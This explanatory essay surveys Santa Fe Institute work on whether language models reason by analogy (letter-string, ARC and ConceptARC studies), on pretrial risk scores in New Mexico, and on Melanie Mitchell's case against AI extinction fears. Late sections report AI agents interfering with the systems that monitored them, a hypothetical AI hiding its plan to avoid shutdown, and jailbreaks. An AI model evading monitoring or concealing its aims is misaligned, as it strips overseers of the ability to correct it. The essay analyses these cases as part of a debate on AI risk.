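In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string puzzle. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. However, the ordinary alphabet appears very often in GPT-3's training data, so the model might have relied on familiarity. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West found that GPT-3 did worse when the alphabet was shuffled.

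Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had moved, and others made of symbols. For example, if b and u swap places, the letter after a is u. Each puzzle displayed its alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, against 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply, most of all with symbols. The difference was smaller on the hardest puzzles, where people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%.

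Lewis and Mitchell found similar weaknesses in other tests. In one, the solver fills a blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. When the blank was in its usual place, the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people scored 71.5%. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4 scored 47.7% and people scored 77.1%. In another test, the solver picks which of two stories is analogous to a third. In Webb's original data, GPT-4 got 16 of 18 right when the correct story came first and 11 of 18 when it came second.

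Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. Webb and colleagues attributed LLMs' errors on shuffled-alphabet puzzles to difficulty with counting, since solving the puzzles requires keeping track of positions in a list, which LLMs do badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it what to use the code for. GPT-4 used code to look up each letter's position and worked out the rule itself. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about the same rate as people, and did much worse without code.

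This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rules, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only an answer, while the version with code could also reason in writing first. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked only to do that.

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) tested children as well as adults and language models. At a Dutch school, 42 children aged 7 to 9 attempted five puzzles in each of three alphabets, as did 62 adults online. Each model took the test about 55 times, with slightly different letters. The table gives the share of correct answers.

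| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did as well with symbols as with familiar letters, but every model did worse with symbols. Trouble with counting explains only part of this. Claude 3.5 could name a letter's neighbours about equally well in all three lists, yet it still did worse on the analogies. All four models could apply rules that need no alphabet, such as repeating a letter. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) suggest a reason in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*. They found that an LLM's internal representations of some concepts, such as "antonym", are consistent, but those of "previous" and "next" are not.

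The four models in the children's study date from 2024 and could write no more than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to work out an answer. The results therefore show what those models could do when answering immediately, and are weak evidence about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length first.

### ARC and ConceptARC

Reasoning models first stood out on a different test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Chollet based the puzzles on ideas that people have from early in life, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry.

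In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85% on ARC-AGI, and the best entry got about 54%. A preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a similar set of tasks. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. By 2026 the leading models were scoring close to the maximum, and Chollet and colleagues had released two harder successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

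Many ARC puzzles combine several concepts, so a high score doesn't show which ones a system has. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people. It isolates 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

### The rules behind the answers

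Beger, Yi and colleagues used ConceptARC to compare a system's score with the ability the test is meant to measure, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026). Most of the team, including Mitchell, is at SFI. They asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the grid and state the rule in words. They then graded the rules by hand as intended, unintended (fitting the examples but missing the concept) or wrong.

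The models received each grid as a table of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed removing the two smallest objects and breaking ties by the colours' digits, which had nothing to do with the puzzle. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

With text input, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. Counting correct grids in the wrong format raises Claude's score to 72.5%. With access to the programming language Python, o3 scored 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

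That comparison depends on how one treats the roughly 19% of people's correct answers for which the rule was missing or too unclear to grade. The paper's appendix lists 3.2% of the human rules as unintended and 4.1% as wrong, which gives the 7%. Leaving out the unclassified rules raises the figure to 9% and shrinks the gap with o3 from 20 percentage points to 18. Counting them all as unintended raises it to 26%, which nearly closes the gap with o3 and exceeds Claude's 19%. The human figure could well be higher than 7%, but this last assumption is very unlikely to be right, since 91% of the human rules that the team could classify were the intended ones, and an unclear sentence is not evidence of a shortcut.

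By my reckoning from the published percentages, o3 gave both the correct grid and the intended rule on 55% of all items. People did so on at least 54%, and on about 67% if their unclassified rules were the intended ones as often as their classified rules were.

Text input may also have led to some of the shortcuts. People never saw the digits, and nobody has tested whether they would also use digits in this way. To see whether models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols in ordinary ARC puzzles. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model's skill depend on the usual digits. The use of symbols alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-4 had done almost equally well with symbols and digits in Lewis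 and Mitchell's grids.

With images, the models had the opposite problem. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right, and with it 29.2%. Yet 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones, compared with about 57% for text. Switching from text to images lowered o3's accuracy by 46 points but its share of intended rules by only 17. It often understood the puzzle but misread the size of the grid or the position of an object. Accuracy alone therefore overstated o3's ability at abstraction with text and understated it with images.

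### PotARCin: five tests of one rule

Someone who has really grasped a rule should be able to do more with it than solve one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, released in September, turned this idea into five tests for each ARC puzzle:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with no mistakes.
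- **Constrained generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** given a transformed grid, find a grid it could have come from.

The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term that Marina Mancoridis and colleagues use for models that can define a concept but fail to apply it. The team tested five models on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 50 new ones they made by hand. Programs check all the answers.

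| Model | Public puzzles, ordinary score | Public, all five tests | Public, all five if independent | New puzzles, ordinary score | New, all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

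On the public puzzles, the rate of passing all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the rate of solving ordinary ARC puzzles. Much of this drop arises because a model that sometimes fails each test will usually pass all five less often than any one of them. Gemini passed each test on 76% to 88% of the puzzles. If its results on the tests were independent, it would have passed all five on 40% of the puzzles, the product of its five pass rates. It actually passed all five on 58%, because puzzles that are easy on one test tend to be easy on the others.

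As a better check, the team examined whether giving GPT-5.4 five different tests exposed more failures than giving it the same test five times. They used 20 puzzles on which the model had already passed every test once. Different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for repeated tests. Without constrained generation, the figures were nearly the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore came from testing the model more often rather than from varying the tests.

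The models' programs provide stronger evidence of a gap between stating a rule and using it. Even when a model's program passed the puzzle's own examples, about 16% of the new pairs it made up were wrong, as were about 10% of its inversions. A person who had written down a correct rule would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the team only checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five tests.

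Scores on the new puzzles were only 1% to 8%, but these puzzles are also harder, and ordinary scores fell on them too. The team mostly used low reasoning effort to save money, but Claude passed all five tests on 37.6% of the public puzzles with extended reasoning and only 21.8% without it. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested, so the scores are probably well below what AI can do now.

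### Abstractions inside the models

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) examines models' internal workings as well as their answers. Two of the researchers, Beger and Ryan Yi, are at SFI. The paper introduces a program that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects and an operation such as recolouring or moving them. The team produced 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked them by hand. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

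The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Solving all ten is a strict standard, since a solver needs to be right about 93% of the time to have an even chance of ten correct answers in a row. But a person who had the right rule would normally keep applying it from one grid to the next, so the result suggests that the model's grasp of many rules was partial or unreliable.

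The internal evidence is more favourable. As a model reads a puzzle, each of its layers represents the puzzle as a long list of numbers. The team measured how often two puzzles with the same operation had more similar representations than two with different operations, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure peaked at 73.4% in Qwen's middle layers and was still 71.6% when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. Puzzles that involved moving an object, for example, tended to group together even when their scenes and rules were quite different. Grouping by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as inside and outside, was weaker, at 64.5%.

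These models have evidently formed some abstractions, though not always the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. Mondorf and colleagues stress that the link with behaviour is only a correlation, because they have not altered the representations to see whether the answers change. Krakauer and colleagues' account of emergence would require that further step. Mondorf's team also trained a much smaller model from scratch. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples, it did so in 58%.

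### Mitchell's advice on evaluating AI

Mitchell has set out six principles for evaluating AI, drawn largely from how psychologists study babies and animals. They include not assuming that a machine's success means what a person's would, testing other explanations with control experiments, varying the test items and learning from errors. A classic example of misleading success is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A psychologist found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. The horse was reacting to tiny movements that people made without realising it.

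Her objections to benchmarks, the fixed sets of items that researchers use to compare AI systems, follow from the same concerns. One objection is contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test items or close copies of them. Developers have trained some models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the public ARC puzzles. The eight reasoning models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new version. Contamination may explain some of that difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder, and the models ranked in a similar order on both versions.

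Mitchell also objects that models can exploit shortcuts in the test items, and that accuracy alone can't show when they do. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar reasoning is sometimes an advantage, as when AI finds patterns in proteins that people have missed. But it is a drawback when a system has to handle new cases as people expect. In one ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked on every grid in the puzzle but would fail if the bottom shape were solid.

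## Data and debate on AI's risks and social effects

Scores can also mislead when they rate people instead of machines. Many US courts use an algorithm to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss a hearing if released before trial. SFI professor Cristopher Moore, a physicist and computer scientist, has studied how well one of these algorithms works in New Mexico.

### Risk scores in New Mexico

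The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a much simpler program than a neural network. It uses a defendant's age and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for new crime and one for failing to appear in court, and in some cases a warning flag for violence. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, examined the records of 15,134 people in the Albuquerque area who faced felony charges between July 2017 and June 2021 and were free for at least part of the time before their cases closed. The table shows how many were charged with committing a new crime while awaiting trial.

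| Released defendants | Number | No new charge | New violent charge | New violent felony charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,134 | 82% | 5% | 3% |
| Original charge was a violent felony | 5,986 | 86% | 7% | 4% |
| Top PSA score for new crime | 1,179 | 71% | 8% | 5% |
| Top score and violence flag | 453 | 71% | 11% | 7% |
| Covered by House Bill 27 (broad reading) | 9,501 | 80% | 6% | 4% |

People with the top score and the flag were more than twice as likely as the average defendant to face a new violent felony charge, so the PSA has some predictive value. But such charges were rare even in this group. Detaining all 453 people would have prevented 30 such charges, or one for every 15 people detained.

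Moore and colleagues tested proposed laws in the same way, since a law that detains everyone who meets some condition is also an algorithm. House Bill 27, which New Mexico's legislature considered in 2022, would have presumed defendants dangerous if they faced certain violent or firearm charges, or had previously missed a hearing or broken the conditions of their release. On a broad reading, the bill covered nearly two thirds of the people in the study. Fewer than 4% of those it covered were charged with a new violent felony, about twice the rate among the rest. The state would have had to jail about 27 of them to prevent one violent felony charge.

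Charges are an imperfect measure of crime. Victims report only about half of aggravated assaults to the police, and some charges are unfounded. However, even if violent felonies were three times as common as the charges for them, about four in five people in the highest-risk group would not have committed one. The data also leave out people whom judges kept in jail throughout, who were presumably more dangerous on average. The study therefore can't show how accurate the PSA would be for everyone the police arrest, but it is strong evidence against using the score to detain many more people than judges already do.

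Moore (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment on the Ground*, points out that most studies count all rearrests together, regardless of how serious the new charges are. In New Mexico, only about 0.1% of released defendants faced a new first-degree felony charge and about 1% a second-degree one, while a third of rearrests were for misdemeanours. A judge who sees only a score of "6" can't tell how likely each kind of charge is. Moore thinks courts need better data more than better algorithms, and people who understand what the scores mean as probabilities. Critics of such algorithms usually worry that they lead to people being jailed unfairly, but in New Mexico prosecutors and politicians complain that the PSA makes dangerous people look safe.

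### The cost of technology and the future of jobs

Other SFI researchers have used data to forecast technological progress. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles:

C(x) = C(1) · x⁻ʷ

Here x is the number of units ever made, C(x) is the cost of one more unit, and w is a constant that differs between technologies. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ. If w is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% per doubling, so a device that costs $100 after a million units will cost $80 after two million and $64 after four million.

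*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law with other forecasting rules, using data on 62 technologies, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. Wright's law did about as well as a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, because production usually grows exponentially. If production rises by 26% a year, it doubles every three years, so a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 7% a year. Both rules gave useful forecasts, though the errors were larger for years further ahead. But the data can't show whether making more of something makes it cheaper, which a government would want to know before subsidising production.

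W. Brian Arthur, who ran SFI's early economics programme, wrote about technology's effect on jobs well before the current AI boom. In *The second economy*, Arthur (2011) described a vast, unseen layer of computers that were taking over business processes, such as checking in airline passengers and tracking freight. He expected it to produce plenty of wealth but fewer jobs, so that the main economic problem would become how to distribute prosperity. He also blamed it for much of the unemployment after the 2008–09 recession. That claim now looks wrong, because US unemployment fell from about 9% when he wrote to below 4% in 2018, but his worry about distribution doesn't depend on it.

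Mitchell is sceptical of more recent forecasts of this kind. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she recalls that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell argues that a job is more than a set of separate tasks, because someone has to fit the tasks together and adapt when circumstances change. This explains well why Hinton was wrong, but it is less reassuring about AI agents, which can plan and carry out long pieces of work instead of one task at a time.

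### Mitchell's case against superintelligence fears

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Mitchell is SFI's best-known sceptic about this risk, and her main argument is about what intelligence is.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that a superintelligent system told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels might decide to get rid of people. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, replied that such a machine makes little sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including "general wisdom and social skills", but Russell's machine fails to understand that people want a stable climate so that they can go on living in it.

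Mitchell thinks this picture comes from treating intelligence as pure calculation, to which a programmer can attach any goal. As in her 2021 paper on fallacies, she ties human intelligence to emotion and a sense of self. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other abilities, by living in human society, and that its common sense and values would restrain how it pursued those goals. She admitted she couldn't prove this. She also thought general AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away, which now looks far too long.

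She supported the argument with a question from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He guessed that it might not, because people can't use the fast machinery of their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. Early LLMs fit this guess well, since GPT-3 made mistakes in three-digit addition while running on chips that did trillions of calculations a second. Human weaknesses may well be inseparable from human intelligence, but a model can get round some of its own by using a calculator or writing a program, as GPT-4 did with the letter-string puzzles.

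In February 2021 Mitchell debated Russell on a podcast run by the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and so in her view wouldn't deserve to be called intelligent. This argument depends partly on how she defines intelligence, because a machine that could do such a thing would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

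Mitchell's 2022 essay in Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, is more careful in discussing AI alignment, the problem of getting machines to do what people want. She recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to guess what she had intended when she made an error and was right surprisingly often. One modern approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals by watching them, so that nobody has to write the goals down. Mitchell objects that ideas such as kindness depend too much on context for the method as it stood. Even honesty has exceptions, because people sometimes want an assistant to withhold the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety. She concludes that machines need humanlike concepts before they can learn ethical ones.

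The essay also criticises Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Mitchell associates the thesis with a machine that has no goals until people insert them, but it would apply equally to a machine whose goals had developed during training in ways nobody planned.

### The Munk Debate of 2023

At a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defended the motion.

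Bengio and Tegmark argued that machines could become smarter than people fairly soon and that nobody yet knew how to control such machines. They added that people might deliberately use them to cause mass harm. Even a small chance of extinction would be a serious threat, so they did not have to show that catastrophe was likely. LeCun replied that engineers would make advanced AI safe step by step, as they had done with aircraft, by building in objectives that kept it under human control. Mitchell called the extinction scenarios speculation without good evidence, pointed to a history of exaggerated fears about technology, and argued that the scenarios drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

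Mitchell and LeCun were on the same side, but their arguments are hard to reconcile. LeCun's plan is for engineers to give a machine the right objectives, but Mitchell had written in 2019 that nobody could easily insert objectives into a generally intelligent machine. If she is right, he loses his main reason for confidence. Her point that some past fears about technology were exaggerated is also weak by itself, because AI differs from earlier technologies in the respect under debate.

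Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Mitchell and LeCun won narrowly under the rules, which reward the side that gains votes. Munk Debates (2023) reports that 3% of people changed their opinions, while Global Nerdy reports a 4% gain for the winners. By either figure, more than 60% still thought AI was an existential threat.

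### Understanding without caring

The strongest reply to Mitchell is that a system can understand what people want and still not pursue it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand very well what his victims want. In an online discussion of Mitchell's 2021 paper on fallacies about AI, one reader accepted that advanced AI would probably have emotions, a sense of self and common sense, but said that sociopaths have these too and nobody would want to give them superhuman intelligence.

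This reply defeats the argument as a general answer to existential risk. Mitchell makes a good case against one kind of dangerous machine, the brilliant but literal-minded one that misunderstands its instructions. LLMs have if anything strengthened her case, since they are far better than DWIM at working out what someone meant by a vague request. But a machine can be dangerous without misunderstanding anything. Common sense would make Russell's climate system more dangerous, because the system has the wrong goal. It would know that people would object to its plan and switch it off, so it would have a reason to hide the plan until they could no longer do so.

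To rule this out, Mitchell needs her further claim that a generally intelligent machine would pick up human values along with its intelligence. The claim has some merit, because LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and they can apply many of them sensibly. But developers then train the models further to please users and succeed at tasks, which can reward other behaviour. Mitchell also says that goals develop during training and nobody can simply insert them. She presents this as a reason for calm, but it seems at least as good a reason for worry, because if she is right, developers have less control over what the goals turn out to be.

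In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents did things their operators plainly did not want, including interfering with the systems that monitored them. The agents understood instructions well enough to do long and complicated work, so that ability doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The incidents don't clearly show why the agents misbehaved. They may have been too eager to finish a job and wrongly assumed they had permission, which is close to the lack of common sense that Mitchell describes. Or they may have known they lacked permission and gone ahead anyway, which is the case her critics fear. None of the incidents came close to threatening humanity, but they make it harder to treat machines acting against people's wishes as science fiction.

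### The dangers Mitchell stresses

Mitchell has always thought AI could do harm. Most of her recent writing for general readers concerns systems that people already use, including a July 2025 column in the journal Science, listed in her *Essays and Book Reviews* as "Why AI chatbots lie to us". In a 2025 review of a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield for the TLS, a British literary weekly, she lists many harms. Lawyers and doctors can rely on things a chatbot has made up. Models show racial and gender bias, and people use them for scams and misinformation. Personal assistants may soon manipulate their users, and criminals may hack AI agents to steal private data. She calls losing control to a superintelligence a more speculative danger, and superintelligence itself "still imaginary".

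"Jagged Intelligence" explains why Mitchell thinks AI systems are hard to trust. A person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do simple sums, so one ability is a guide to another. AI's abilities are much more uneven. In one study, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as mentioning that five of the kiwis to be counted were a bit smaller than average. All the models did substantially worse. Newer models may well solve these problems, but Mitchell's concern is that users can't tell in advance where the next failure will be. Her example of jailbreaking also supports her critics. Developers train a model at length to refuse dangerous requests, but a cleverly worded prompt still gets it to comply, so its behavior doesn't reliably reflect whatever it has learned about what they want.

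Mitchell is also scientific co-director of a $20 million, five-year project, led by Brown University, on AI assistants in mental health. People already turn to chatbots when they can't afford or find a therapist, but the Santa Fe Institute lists flattery, bias and encouragement of harmful behaviour among the chatbots' faults. The researchers plan to develop rigorous ways to evaluate such systems, aiming to help human therapists rather than replace them. Melanie Moses, who led SFI's Foundations of Intelligence project with Mitchell, is working on how the systems handle law and justice.

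### Agents or cultural technologies

Mitchell argues that the metaphors people use for AI affect how they regulate it. Most people think of a chatbot as an individual agent, partly because it uses the word "I". Some scholars prefer to see LLMs as a cultural technology, like writing, libraries or markets, which gives people access to what others have learned. The choice of metaphor matters for copyright. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks. The comparison would fail if a model were more like a library, because a library has no right to hand out illegal copies.

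How people see AI also affects which safety rules they want. According to The Yale Review essay, people who see AI as a new tool might regulate it like cars or medical devices, while those who see it as an agent that might turn against them will want stricter rules, such as limits on the computing power used for training or proof that a system won't deceive anyone.

She is right that the metaphor matters, but the contrast in regulation is smaller than it looks. Makers of high-risk medical devices must give regulators evidence of safety before selling them, a stricter requirement than most AI companies face. The library comparison also fits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that logs into other computers and acts there. A regulator could avoid choosing between the metaphors by basing the rules on what a system can do, since a model that can break into a computer network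 needs controls whether or not anyone calls it a mind.

### Other views at SFI

Others connected with SFI frame the subject differently. In June 2026 the institute held a closed meeting with OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how AI is changing the intelligence of people, organisations and societies. The institute's announcement, *AI and Multi-scale Human Intelligence* (2026), asks which uses of AI erode human expertise, and who is responsible when people and machines make a political decision together. These risks don't depend on whether a machine has goals of its own. For example, a government could lose the ability to check an AI's advice because its staff had stopped practising their own skills.

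A working group on 17 and 18 September 2026 considered a more radical idea, that humans and AI could combine in something like symbiogenesis, the process by which separate organisms form a new kind of life. The complex cells of animals and plants arose this way, when one simple cell took in another. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that the group wanted an alternative to the two usual stories, in which AI either dominates people or serves them as a tool. James Evans, an external professor at SFI and one of the organisers, said that AI might in some sense become "part of us". The group thinks the idea could change research on AI safety, and it plans a position paper and experiments on combined human and machine systems.

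Google partly paid for the meeting, and two of the four organisers work there, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who is also an external professor at SFI. Google gains if people come to see dependence on AI as a natural step in evolution, though that doesn't make the idea wrong. The biology is also less comforting than the word "symbiosis" suggests. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. A merger like this can greatly benefit the combined organism and still leave one partner with no independence, so people would need to know whether they would be that partner.
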